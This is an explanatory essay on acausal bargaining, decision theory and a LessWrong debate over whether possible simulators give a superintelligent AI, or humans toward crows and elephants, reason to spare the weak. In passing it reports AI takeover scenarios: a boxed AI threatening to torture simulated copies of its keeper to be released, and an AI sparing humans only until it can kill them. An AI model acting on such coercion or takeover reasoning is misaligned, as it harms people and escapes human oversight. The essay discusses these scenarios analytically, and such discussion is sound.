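# Animals' Gods and Acausal Bargaining with Possible Simulators

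## Simulators, predictions and deals without contact

Two agents stand in an acausal relation if neither can signal or otherwise influence the other. Acausal bargaining (or acausal trade) is a supposed kind of cooperation in which each such agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and people have since applied it to how the strong should treat the weak. Some argue that a powerful AI should spare humans because it may be in a simulation whose makers would reward mercy. According to a 2024 reply, humans who accept this argument should treat crows and elephants well on similar grounds, because in other histories those animals' lineages may have produced powerful civilisations (the animals' "gods") that care what happens to their kin.

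Both arguments mix ordinary self-interest under uncertainty with something much stranger, and it takes a little machinery to tell which is which.

### The simulation argument

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the simulation argument in 2003, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He assumes that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences, and he estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could afford enormous numbers of "ancestor simulations", detailed re-creations of people like its own forebears. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at roughly the human level that reach maturity, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs (counting those that run none). If each simulation holds about as many people as one civilisation's history before maturity, then the fraction of people with human-like experiences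 who live in simulations is

fN / (fN + 1).

The fraction can be close to one even if few civilisations reach maturity. If only one in a hundred does, and those that do run a thousand simulations each on average, fN is 10 and about 91% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of three claims holds: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor simulations, or nearly all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. In the 2003 paper he divides his credence roughly evenly among the three, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated.

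Moving from the fraction of people who are simulated to a credence about oneself requires a further premise, a principle of indifference. Under this principle, someone who knows that a fraction x of the people with experiences like theirs are simulated, and has no other relevant information, should have credence x that they are simulated. This is a self-locating credence, an estimate of which of several similar people one is.

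Later writers have given much weight to a remark near the end of Bostrom's paper. Simulators would be like gods to the people inside a simulation, able to watch everything and to intervene. Nobody can be certain of living in base reality (the world that is not itself simulated), so everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish their conduct, perhaps by moral criteria. People who do live in base reality share this doubt, so even they have some reason to behave well. But Bostrom raises moral criteria only as a possibility, and offers no argument that simulators would care about decency more than about, say, entertainment.

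The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the indifference principle. He imagines waking in a white room with a number on his hand and a sign saying that ten people are in rooms like this one, nine of them simulated, each with a random number. 90% confidence that he is simulated seems about right. Now suppose the sign adds that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles and the tenth is human. If he looks down and sees human hands, his confidence should be near 0%. Carlsmith thinks the real case resembles the squid room more than it first appears. Future historians would get many details wrong, so probably none of their simulated people would see exactly the books on his shelf. He does see them, so if the standard story is true, he can tell which person in it he is. The indifference principle gives no rule for treating the tentacles as relevant information and the books as irrelevant,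 as its defenders will want to do.

Carlsmith does not believe that his bookshelf proves he is real, so he rebuilds the argument on prior probabilities. Before any observations, a world with those books in base reality is no likelier than a world of the same structure with those books in any given one of its nine simulations. Anyone who gives 5% to being the unsimulated observer in such a world must then give at least 45% to being one of the nine simulated ones. He thinks this version is better but also distrusts it, because a large enough number of possibilities can outweigh almost anything. Suppose that a strange kind of world contains a thousand places where one's observations might occur, and that each of those possibilities is ten times less likely than the ordinary story. The strange world is still a hundred times likelier overall. An agent's credence in being simulated therefore depends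 heavily on priors that nobody has much justification for, and counting observers does not solve that problem.

### Simulated agents and predicted agents

An agent inside a simulation affects its simulator. If it shares food with a rival, the contents of the simulator's computer change, the simulator can read the change, and a reward or a shutdown follows by ordinary causes. The agent's only difficulty is that it does not know where it is. Let s be its self-locating credence in being simulated, c the cost of behaving decently, and R the reward that a simulator would certainly give for it. The agent bears the cost wherever it is and collects the reward only if simulated, so decency pays when sR > c. With a reward worth a thousand times the cost, a credence above 0.1% is enough. (If the reward is itself uncertain, its probability multiplies the left-hand side, and that is where most of the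 trouble comes in.)

A nastier version of the same structure comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Scott Alexander (2018) retells it in *The Hour I First Believed* as "simulation capture". An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, all now hearing the same message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If the keeper believes this, he gives himself about a one-in-a-million chance of being the original, so he has a selfish reason to open the box. He needs no unusual decision theory to reach this conclusion, because if he is a copy, his answer determines what happens to him.

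An agent in base reality has no such connection with beings in another history. Those beings may predict what the agent does, perhaps from the laws of physics or from a general theory of how minds evolve, and may act on the prediction. Only this relation is strictly acausal, because neither side can affect anything in the other's history, so the beings cannot give the agent anything. At most, good predictors would have predicted different conduct if the agent had been disposed to it.

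An agent in base reality that does not know where it is will still weigh sR against c, and may reasonably decide to behave well, although it will lose that bet. An agent that knows it is in base reality has no such bet to make, so any reason it has to please distant predictors must come from a different account of rational choice.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Three such accounts matter, and one example shows how their reasoning differs. A player and a near-copy of that player sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the copy's.

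| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Let p be the probability that the copy acts as the player does, whether the player cooperates or defects. A player who cooperates can expect 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p, and a player who defects can expect 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better news when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so an evidential player cooperates. At p = 0.6, the payoffs are 1.8 and 2.6, so the player defects.

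Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose effects are best. The player's choice has no effect on the copy's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability q that the copy cooperates when evaluating either option. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. The calculation doesn't depend on p, so the result is the same even when p is 1. Two perfect copies who both reason causally will defect and get 1 each, whereas two evidential reasoners would get 3 each.

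David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that this is a version of an older puzzle. In Newcomb's problem a person may take a visible thousand dollars, and also receives a million if and only if some process has predicted that they would leave the thousand alone. Lewis observes that the best predictive process would be a simulation, a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament. The most readily available replica is another human being in the same spot, and it can be quite a bad one. Let A be the person's credence that the prediction is right if they take the thousand, and B the same if they decline it. Taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − A) and declining it is worth 1,000,000B, so the evidential reasoner declines when the average of A and B exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is 0.001 and the threshold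 is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The 5/7 in the table is much higher because defecting there gains one or two points, while the copy's cooperation is worth only three or four. How good a prediction must be before it matters to an evidential reasoner therefore depends on the stakes.

Lewis would take the thousand, and would defect, however exact the replica, because his choice does not affect the other's. John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a perfectly symmetrical and deterministic universe in which he has a mirror-image double. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie agrees that he does not cause the second throw, but says he can ensure it by throwing. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as good as causation for getting things done. He also thinks quasi-causation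 comes in degrees. In his version of the dilemma, with a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand, he still sees strong reasons to cooperate with a computer replica that fails to match him 8% of the time.

Leslie's best argument against Lewis concerns an actor who watches a player and tries to copy each move. With the same sums at stake, Leslie thinks the player could have good grounds to cooperate even if the actor slipped up 49% of the time, which would still be accurate enough to meet Lewis's threshold. The familiar argument that defecting leaves the player better off whatever the other does looks just as persuasive in a four-cell table for this case, where it is plainly bad advice. This shows that the table alone proves nothing. But I doubt it would persuade Lewis, who can reply that the player causes the actor's choice but not the replica's, and that this difference was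 always the point at issue.

Appealing to results doesn't settle the dispute either, because neither side has found a premise that the other must accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) considers a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most of those who take both leave with a thousand. Schwarz still holds that taking both is rational, because a person who can see what is in the boxes is certain to get a thousand dollars more by doing so. His opponents judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the people who follow it do.

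The third account is updateless decision theory: follow the policy one would have chosen before learning one's own situation. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the position of a program that receives some input and must return an output. If another program elsewhere is logically equivalent to it, in the sense that both always give the same output for the same input, then settling one output settles the other. Wei Dai counts this among the "logical consequences" of a choice. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version in exact form. Before it receives any input, the agent considers every possible policy f, a complete rule matching inputs to outputs, and computes

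EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where E runs over the ways the world might go, U(E) is how good each is, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent thinks E is if f is its policy. It then picks the best policy and, whatever it later observes, returns the output which that policy prescribes.

Against an exact copy, a policy of cooperating yields 3 and a policy of defecting yields 1, so the updateless agent cooperates. For a near-copy, let k be the chance that it runs the same procedure as the agent, and suppose that it otherwise tosses a fair coin. Cooperating is then worth 3k + 1.5(1 − k) and defecting 1k + 3(1 − k), so the updateless agent cooperates when k > 3/7. At k = 3/7, the near-copy acts as the agent does 5/7 of the time, which is also the threshold for cooperation under evidential decision theory. The two theories agree in this example, though for different reasons.

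They need not agree about partners who are merely similar. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, one participant imagines two people who each write an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's AI, with the code hidden. If the two people would defect themselves, it seems they should write programs that defect, no matter how good the programs' decision theory is. The participant admits to being confused about this. The problem bears directly on deals between unlike minds, where neither party can assume that the other uses the same decision procedure.

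### Counterfactual mugging

The counterfactual mugging is the case in which updateless agents choose differently from everyone else. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced it with a request for $100 and a possible prize of $10,000. Alexander's version uses God and more lopsided sums. God, whose predictions are always right, decided yesterday to flip a coin today. If it landed heads, he would ask a certain person for $5. If it landed tails, he would give that person $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that the person would have paid the $5 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and God asks for the $5.

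Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the flip, the million is no longer available and paying only costs $5. A causal reasoner then refuses because paying has no good effects, and an evidential reasoner refuses because paying is no longer evidence of anything good to come. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives both verdicts and contrasts them with the updateless verdict, which is to pay. The encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that both reasoners would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the flip, and it treats their change of mind as a defect in their theories.

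Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* have argued over this at length. The case for paying is that a person who could bind themselves in advance would do so, and a rational agent should pay without being bound. An AI able to rewrite itself would make itself an agent that pays before the coin was tossed. Against this, one commenter insists that committing before a toss differs from committing after it, and that ignoring the result means ignoring evidence. Another invents "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused to pay. A further commenter replies that in the story the mugger has actually appeared and No-mega has not. That seems right about the story, but it is of little help to anyone bargaining with beings in other histories, because none of those beings have appeared.

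A variant in the same thread makes paying look better. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse get nothing. But these payers get richer in the world they actually live in, while Nesov's victim does not. To pay in the original case, an agent has to care about a branch that did not happen, or at least did not happen to it. One commenter says that an agent that cares only about its own branch can keep its money.

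The prediction would seem less strange if it involved simulation. If the predictor works by running a copy of the person, then the person being asked may be the copy, whose "yes" causes the prize in the ordinary way. A comment headed *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?* raises a difficulty for this reading. Suppose the predictor asks for $101, offers a prize of only $100, and runs two simulations. Someone who spreads credence evenly over the original and the two copies is two-thirds confident of being a copy. If they also think that a copy's answer secures the prize, paying looks worth (2/3 × 100) − (1/3 × 101), or about $33. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying loses fifty cents on average. Reasoning from the number of copies can therefore favour paying when choosing a policy in advance favours refusing. A predictor also need not simulate anyone. As a commenter under Nesov's post points out, it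 might work out a decision just by checking which decision theory the person follows, in which case the person could not be a copy.

### Trade between histories, and measure

Alexander published his essay on April Fools' Day and presents it as speculation, but it explains acausal trade clearly. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. The first player thinks of an offer. The second learns of it from the simulation and decides whether to accept, and the first learns of the decision the same way. Each can check that the other will keep the deal, so they cooperate without exchanging messages.

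He then moves the players into different universes. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, and the other wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip-maker leaves alone a small, undeveloped civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cannot affect each other's choices, but each choice affects the other player's payoff. Between universes, neither party's choice has any causal effect on the other. The protector receives nothing, and gains only in that the civilisation it wanted to survive did survive. Such a deal therefore requires partners who care about what happens in places they can never reach, and who can work out what is being done there on their behalf. Each must also act because of what it predicts the other will do. If the paperclip-maker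 would have spared the civilisation anyway, the protector has wasted a star. A partner who reasons causally would not take part, since its side of the bargain uses resources and has no useful effects. Alexander's superintelligences can model whole universes from first principles, but humans cannot, and would have to guess whether their partners exist, what they want and what terms they would accept.

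Another question is how much weight, or measure, each world or history should get when value is added up over many of them. Alexander answers with the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically coherent universe exists, and adds that simpler ones exist "more". Wei Dai treats the weights as part of the agent's preferences. His agent has a list of possible worlds, each of them a program, and preferences about how all of them should go. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, these preferences reduce to a probability for each world and a value for each way it might run. He lists two problems as unsolved, how to reason under mathematical uncertainty and how to turn vague human wishes into preferences over programs.

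Suppose an agent loses c by following a policy in histories of total measure m. In histories of total measure M, following the policy raises by p the chance that partners elsewhere bring about something worth b to the agent. The policy is worth adopting when pMb > mc. In Alexander's mugging, p is 1 and the two branches have equal measure, so handing over the $5 is easily worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the branch with the million has less than 1/200,000 of the measure of the branch with the request. We know the measures for a coin toss, but we can only guess M and p for a history in which crows or elephants took the place of humans.

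## The argument from animals' gods

The idea that crows and elephants might have powerful relatives in other histories comes from a comment thread. In the LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) had proposed that if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, it should simulate worlds like ours and reward any AI inside them that spares its humans. Near the end, he considers the possibility that we are in a simulation ourselves and tentatively concludes that this shouldn't change what we do. He thinks an AI could make a good guess at what its simulators want, but that humans can't make a comparable guess beyond ordinary morality.

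Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who comments as TsviBT, disagreed. He replied that people should avoid severely offending "Corvid-god and Cetacean-god and Neanderthal-god and Elephant-god", with at least about as much care as they think an AI in Matolcsi's simulation should take in how it treats humans.

Corvids are the crow family, which includes ravens and jays. A Corvid-god is a superintelligent AI, or the civilisation that controls one, in a history where a corvid lineage developed advanced technology. The word "god" refers only to its power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the AI is "friendly", meaning that it pursues what its makers value. An AI that had killed its makers and turned their universe into paperclips would have no particular interest in the crows in ours.

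Benson-Tilsen never set the argument out in steps, but it needs five premises:

1. Histories in which another animal lineage built a friendly superintelligence have appreciable measure.
2. The heirs of that lineage care what happens to animals like their ancestors in our history.
3. They can tell how humans treat those animals.
4. Humans can tell what the heirs want.
5. The heirs would repay good treatment with something worth more to humans than the treatment costs.

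If all five hold, even people who don't care about crows have a reason to treat them well. If the heirs are running our world as a simulation, that reason is ordinary self-interest. If they can only predict us from a history of their own, the argument also depends on evidential or updateless decision theory.

### Could another lineage have done it?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, then on the few planets where it does evolve, it will mostly evolve late, as it did on ours. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment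 of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, list the five candidates that later writers have favoured most: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They offer an alternative model with no hard steps, in which human evolution had to wait until the Earth's surface became habitable for each new kind of organism. They don't claim that they have refuted Carter or that the evolution of our own species was inevitable.

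Most of this dispute doesn't matter for crows and elephants. Their ancestors had already passed every candidate hard step except the last, the emergence of a technological species, so a history that branched off from ours fifty million years ago needs at most one more hard step. Suppose a planet full of complex animals typically takes a time T to produce a technological species, and T is much longer than the time t available. The chance of success is then about t/T. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. With a billion years available, the chance is roughly 10% if T is 10 billion years and roughly 1% if T is 100 billion years. Nobody knows T, and our own existence is little evidence about it, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where the step had happened.

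*Paleontological Tests* (2007) points out that dolphins have had brains large for their body size for some 20 million years without building a radio telescope, and that octopuses have not built one after 600 million years of evolution separate from ours. A big brain may be necessary for technology, but it is evidently not sufficient, particularly for an animal that lives underwater and has no hands. These limits are a bigger problem for the Cetacean-god than for the Elephant-god, since elephants live on land and can grasp things with their trunks.

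A technological lineage must also build a superintelligence that preserves its values, which nobody yet knows how to do. The measure of histories with a Corvid-god is probably above zero, but defensible estimates of it could differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Would the heirs care?

Matolcsi agrees that people should treat animals well and that the simulation argument adds a little extra reason to do so, but he doesn't think this reason is comparable to an AI's reason for sparing humans. He doesn't expect many future humans to simulate worlds in which crows industrialise while primates never evolve past baboons, then reward the crows for being kind to the baboons. If humans won't do this for baboons, it is hard to see why crows' descendants would do it for crows. Some simulators may care about animal welfare, but Matolcsi would count that as part of general morality, and he sees no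 reason to think that more simulators care about cleverer animals.

Benson-Tilsen replied that they probably do have more, because the descendants of the cleverer animals of perhaps fifty million years ago own a larger share of the universe across all histories and might want to bargain with human-owned universes. This is a reason to think that the descendants would have many resources, but it doesn't show that they would use any of them for crows.

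Matolcsi accepted that they might want to bargain, but doubted that they would care much about relatives who had never become sapient. He said that humans don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. He also argued that some of humanity's heirs may be people who were alive in 2024, who remember fearing that an AI would kill their families and wishing that someone had made commitments to prevent it. In contrast, no crow fifty million years ago fought a war against primates and resolved, if it won, to create simulations that would protect crows wherever it had lost. Benson-Tilsen didn't answer this.

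Some evidence about baboons and hippos comes from *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019), which reports an online survey with 3,500 raters and photographs of 52 species. Each rater saw 22 pairs of photographs and answered one of two questions about every pair, either whose feelings they could understand better or which they would save first if both were in mortal danger. A species' compassion score is the probability that raters would save it over another species picked at random. The scores ranged from 0.79 down to 0.08, falling with the time since a species' ancestors separated from ours and levelling off at about 565 million years. Empathy scores followed a similar pattern, and the researchers found no sudden drop at any of the usual moral boundaries, such as the one between vertebrates and other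 animals.

So people do favour their evolutionary kin, but Matolcsi said only that they don't favour baboons *much*. Baboons separated from our line about 30 million years ago, and hippos about 90 million. If compassion fell at a steady rate over the range that Miralles and colleagues measured, those extra 60 million years would put the hippo's score seven or eight percentage points below the baboon's. The raters gave nothing up when they clicked on a photograph, whereas a Corvid-god would have to spend resources.

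A civilisation descended from crows might be more generous to other species than we are. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, reviews research on this bias and reports that it can change. People often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees or fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care, and a superintelligent civilisation would presumably know a great deal about other animals. However, this wider sympathy helps the argument less than it seems to. If the Corvid-god cares about anything that can suffer, it wants us to spare hens as well as crows, so its ancestry no longer matters and the argument returns to Matolcsi's general morality.

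Kinship poses a further problem, which Matolcsi's point about memory makes worse. Nate Soares, whose essay Matolcsi was answering, doubts that species that win control of their universes would spend much on saving aliens in general. He expects them to concentrate on creatures more like themselves, including those that branched off from them recently. For a Corvid-god, the closest such creatures would be intelligent crows in histories where crow-built AI went wrong. Those crows could have feared for their families and hoped for rescue, just as Matolcsi does. Our own crows would be much less like the Corvid-god. If crows needed another half a billion years to produce a civilisation, as the longer estimates of how long intelligence takes to evolve allow, its members would be far more distant from our crows than we are from baboons.

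The heirs could still care. People spend money on protecting chimpanzees without chimpanzees asking them to. Matolcsi uses similar reasoning in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where he suggests that people might be especially nice to young AIs, because the descendants of those AIs are plausible simulators and might care about their "younger brothers". He adds that this makes little difference to him, because he already thinks humans have obligations towards the AIs they create. By the same reasoning, crows' heirs might care about their distant cousins, though the relation is much weaker.

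### Prediction, wishes and payment

If the heirs are running our world, they can observe how we treat crows, but otherwise they have to predict it. LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade* notes that the parties to such a deal cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or enforcement, so they can only rely on prediction.

A superintelligence might predict roughly how a species like ours would treat birds, but to make a deal it also has to know whether the expected payment changes what we do. As in the trade between the paperclip-maker and the protector of sentient beings, paying for what would have happened anyway is a waste. A Corvid-god therefore has no reason to pay someone who feeds crows out of affection, and would look instead for people who would feed them only in return for payment. Those people would have to be responding to its offer, and it isn't clear that anyone can do this yet. James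 Faville, another commenter under Matolcsi's post, says that humans cannot currently make their decisions logically dependent on those of aliens.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sees a similar difficulty for AIs. Most of the sacrifices an AI would make to spare humans come during its takeover and immediately afterwards, when it may still be poor at predicting distant partners. Its partners would know that its early actions didn't depend on theirs, and the AI would know that they knew, so the trade would not happen. Greenblatt thinks a well-specified, binding commitment from humanity might overcome this difficulty.

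It is hard to establish what the heirs would want. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an AI might find humanity's heirs easier to model than those of crocodiles, because it has humans to study, but humans likewise have crows to study. He adds that going from no acausal trade to trade with humanity's heirs looks like a bigger leap than going from there to trade with the heirs of corvids or whales, though he says he doesn't know. He may be right about whether such trade is possible, but that leaves the terms unclear. We can learn what crows like by studying them, but not what their descendants would value after millions of years of evolution and a technological revolution. A fair guess is that they would at least want us not to torment crows, but we don't know whether they would also want us to cull hawks or breed cleverer crows.

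Another commenter asked why other AIs in the multiverse couldn't outbid humanity for the fate of Earth. Matolcsi answered that he would give up a galaxy in the worlds where humanity wins to keep Earth in the worlds where it loses, and that few other minds would have so strong an interest in a particular part of our universe, since they have nothing there that they already want to protect. He didn't apply this argument to animals, but an animal's god that cared about its kin would be an exception, because its relatives are already here and it might give up a great deal for them.

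An animals' god could reward us directly if we were in its simulation. If it existed in another history, it could only do things there that humans would value, such as protecting the local primates. Many people might not think this worth much, as Matolcsi's remark about baboons suggests. Leaving crows alone costs almost nothing, while giving elephants enough land or ending chicken farming would be expensive. The argument also leads to a strange ranking of animals, in which those whose lineages had good prospects of developing technology count for more, whether or not they suffer more. Hens might still benefit if the heirs descend from some very early bird and regard every living bird as a relation.

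### The crocodile figures

Benson-Tilsen gives numbers only when discussing crocodiles. In another part of the discussion, he worries that some nonhuman coalition may have far more bargaining power than humanity's heirs because it arose millions of years earlier. His example is the pseudosuchians. Popular Science's *Tracing the crocodiles’ curious evolutionary family tree* describes them as reptiles more closely related to crocodiles than to birds. Most had died out by the end of the Triassic, about 201 million years ago, but one branch survived and gave rise to the crocodiles.

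Benson-Tilsen gives an example in which the pseudosuchians had a 20% chance of producing a friendly AI. In that case, 20% of histories counted from the Triassic end up with a crocodile-god, perhaps 5% produce humans, and only 0.01% produce a god with humane values. The crocodile-gods therefore have 2,000 times the measure of the humane ones. Arriving early helps the pseudosuchians only because they get the first chance, and histories in which they succeed may never produce humans.

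He invented these figures for illustration, and both numbers in the ratio are questionable. If 5% of histories produce humans and 0.01% produce humane gods, only one human civilisation in 500 builds a friendly superintelligence. If one in ten did, the ratio would fall from 2,000 to 40. The 20% also looks much too high, because crocodiles have made so little progress towards technology in the past 200 million years.

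Even so, the figures are useful for seeing how the premises interact. Suppose that treating crocodiles well costs humans 1 unit in every history that contains them. If the crocodile-gods care, they will pay 10 units for it, which is the ratio in Matolcsi's own proposal, where an AI gets ten planets for sparing one. Let there be a one-half chance that our policy makes the difference to whether they pay, and a one-half chance that we have guessed their wishes correctly. Finally, let a be the chance that they care enough to pay at all. Across all histories, the expected gain and cost of treating crocodiles well are

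gain = 0.20 × a × ½ × ½ × 10 = 0.5a

cost = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

The policy is worthwhile if a is above 10%. It gains five times as much as it gives up at a = 50%, but only a tenth as much at a = 1%.

The crocodile-gods' measure also matters. Even if they certainly care about crocodiles, the policy stops being worthwhile once their share of histories drops below 2%. But that limit assumes a reward only ten times as large as the sacrifice. A being with a galaxy's resources could easily offer a million times the sacrifice if it wanted to, and the share needed would then be only one in five million. The result depends mainly on the premise that the gods care, because their concern determines how large a reward they offer, and if they are indifferent they offer none, however large their measure.

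The ratio of 2,000 is more troublesome for an AI deciding whose wishes to consult. Suppose that the humane gods are certain to reward the AI, and that the crocodile-gods would offer the same amount if they rewarded it at all. The AI should then prefer the crocodile-gods if their chance of rewarding it is above one in 2,000, or 0.05%. On these figures, Matolcsi would have to show that nonhuman heirs are more than 2,000 times less likely than human heirs to care about their kin. If the ratio is only 40, a chance below 2.5% is enough. The comparison also assumes that the AI must choose between the two groups of gods, but it might be able to spare both humans and crocodiles. Conflicts between gods are a separate problem.

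### Now or later

Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, thought Benson-Tilsen had the timing wrong. He said people should consider what the Corvid-god wants in the future, when they also consider building Matolcsi's simulations. Matolcsi was describing something humans might do later, and wasn't asking them to behave differently now.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the right time is the first moment you could make an agreement with your simulators. Some people think they can already do this. If they are right, they should stop being mean to corvids immediately, because the Corvid-god would give them a substantial amount of what they like in return for stopping as soon as possible.

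Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi does expect *AIs* to act before they can build powerful simulations, since he expects them not to kill all the humans. Shlegeris suggested that an AI could keep people alive until it had such simulations, then kill them if the trade turned out not to work. The AI would then at least avoid giving up a small share of sunlight to humanity in the long term. But Greenblatt thought most of the expected loss comes earlier, from keeping humans alive and happy while the AI is not yet very intelligent. (The AI could presumably reduce this loss a lot by scanning everyone's brain and killing their bodies, but people obviously don't want that.) Shlegeris conceded the asymmetry was smaller than he had made it sound, though he still expected those AIs to have thought about the matter much more than humans have so far.

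This last difference is a good reason to postpone bargaining, but it doesn't justify continuing as before. An AI that spares humans now can still change its mind. The comparable policy for humans would be to avoid irreversibly harming crows and elephants now, and leave any bargaining to better-informed successors. Once a species is extinct, there is much less to bargain over. For example, humans can no longer help any living Neanderthals, whatever the Neanderthal-god would have offered.

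Waiting has another weakness if the heirs want something now. Shlegeris advises against committing to Matolcsi's scheme, because acausal trade could be dangerous. He recommends committing only to think carefully about it later. Wei Dai doubts that anything people do today could bind their successors. If he is right, a Corvid-god has little reason to reward today's humans for promising that future humans will be kind.

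If we are in a simulation, however, we can't choose when the judging begins, because anyone who is going to judge our treatment of crows is already watching it. There may be no such judge. Matolcsi notes that in the kind of simulation he proposes, the AI is being tested, and the simulators may not expect anything of the humans.

### Diets and copies

Another argument connects acausal reasoning with animals without appealing to animals' gods. *Veganism and Acausal Trade* begins by noting that the United States slaughters about 24.3 chickens and 0.37 pigs per person each year. A broiler chicken spends about twelve weeks in confinement, so chickens spend an average of 5.6 minutes in confinement for every minute an American lives. The post then takes up an argument from Shahar's book *Why It's OK to Eat Meat* that a single purchase will almost certainly not change how many animals farmers raise,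 because supermarkets plan for fluctuating sales.

The post's answer relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality. A shopper has countless copies in other branches who have the same experiences and relevant brain circuits, and who do whatever the shopper does. In some of those branches, buying meat causes the supermarket to order more. The shopper's decision to buy meat therefore leads to extra factory farming somewhere, even if it has no effect locally.

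This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy than to acausal trade, the author's term for it, because the copies all want the same thing and exchange nothing. This reasoning uses none of the five premises about animals' heirs.

The argument may not need the copies. Suppose a supermarket orders 1,000 more chickens whenever its sales pass some threshold, and each purchase has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering an order. If 1,000 copies each buy a chicken, on average one of them triggers an order for 1,000 more, or one extra chicken per copy. A single shopper in a single world gets the same answer from ordinary expected value, 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, and a commenter under the post makes much the same point. If Shahar is right that the chance is far smaller, it is smaller for the copies too, and the average effect per shopper falls. A causal reasoner can therefore accept or reject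 this case for vegetarianism without considering other worlds, but could not do the same for a bargain with a predictor in another history.

### The parity argument in both directions

Benson-Tilsen claims that people who expect an AI to spare humans for fear of simulators must treat animals well for the same reason. Someone who is confident that the AI would spare us can conclude that we should be kinder to crows. But someone who is sure that the Corvid-god gives us no reason to do anything can instead conclude that an AI would have no reason to spare us either.

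Many readers will find the second conclusion more natural. Humans already have power over other species, and few people who hear about the Corvid-god are likely to change how they live. An AI might respond the same way to hypothetical humans in another history. Several commenters on Matolcsi's post raised similar doubts without mentioning crows. One, with the username Ape in the coat, thinks people are confused about reasoning from their own existence and assume that an AI will be confused in exactly the same way. Mitchell Porter compares such theories to particle physics before 2012, when physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson but also wrote thousands of papers about accompanying particles that have not been found. Matolcsi himself thinks it quite plausible that an AI would dismiss simulations and acausal trade as unreal and kill everyone.

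One of the two arguments can succeed even if the other fails. The strength of each depends on the measure of the possible patrons, how likely they are to care, and what they would offer in return. Matolcsi can consistently hold that an AI has a strong reason to spare humans while we have only a weak one to be kind to crows, because some of humanity's heirs would remember wanting the deal and because an AI has a better idea of what its simulators want. To persuade him that our reason is stronger, Benson-Tilsen would need evidence that the heirs of crows would care about crows, or a measure weighted so heavily towards those heirs that even a slight chance of their caring was enough. Similarly, a sceptic who rejects the argument about crows must show that the same objection applies to the argument about humans. Our ignorance of what a Corvid-god would want is a poor reason to doubt that humanity's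 heirs would want humans spared. The lack of any contact with such beings is a better reason for doubt, because an AI in base reality could no more hear from humanity's heirs than we can hear from the heirs of crows.

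## An AI that may be simulated and the humans in its power

The parity argument is only as strong as the argument it starts from, that possible simulators give a powerful AI a reason to spare humans. That argument began in 2007 as a threat, but by 2024 it had become an offer of specific amounts in return for sparing humans. Much of the dispute about it concerns whether anyone would have the resources to provide those amounts.

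### From a threat to an offer

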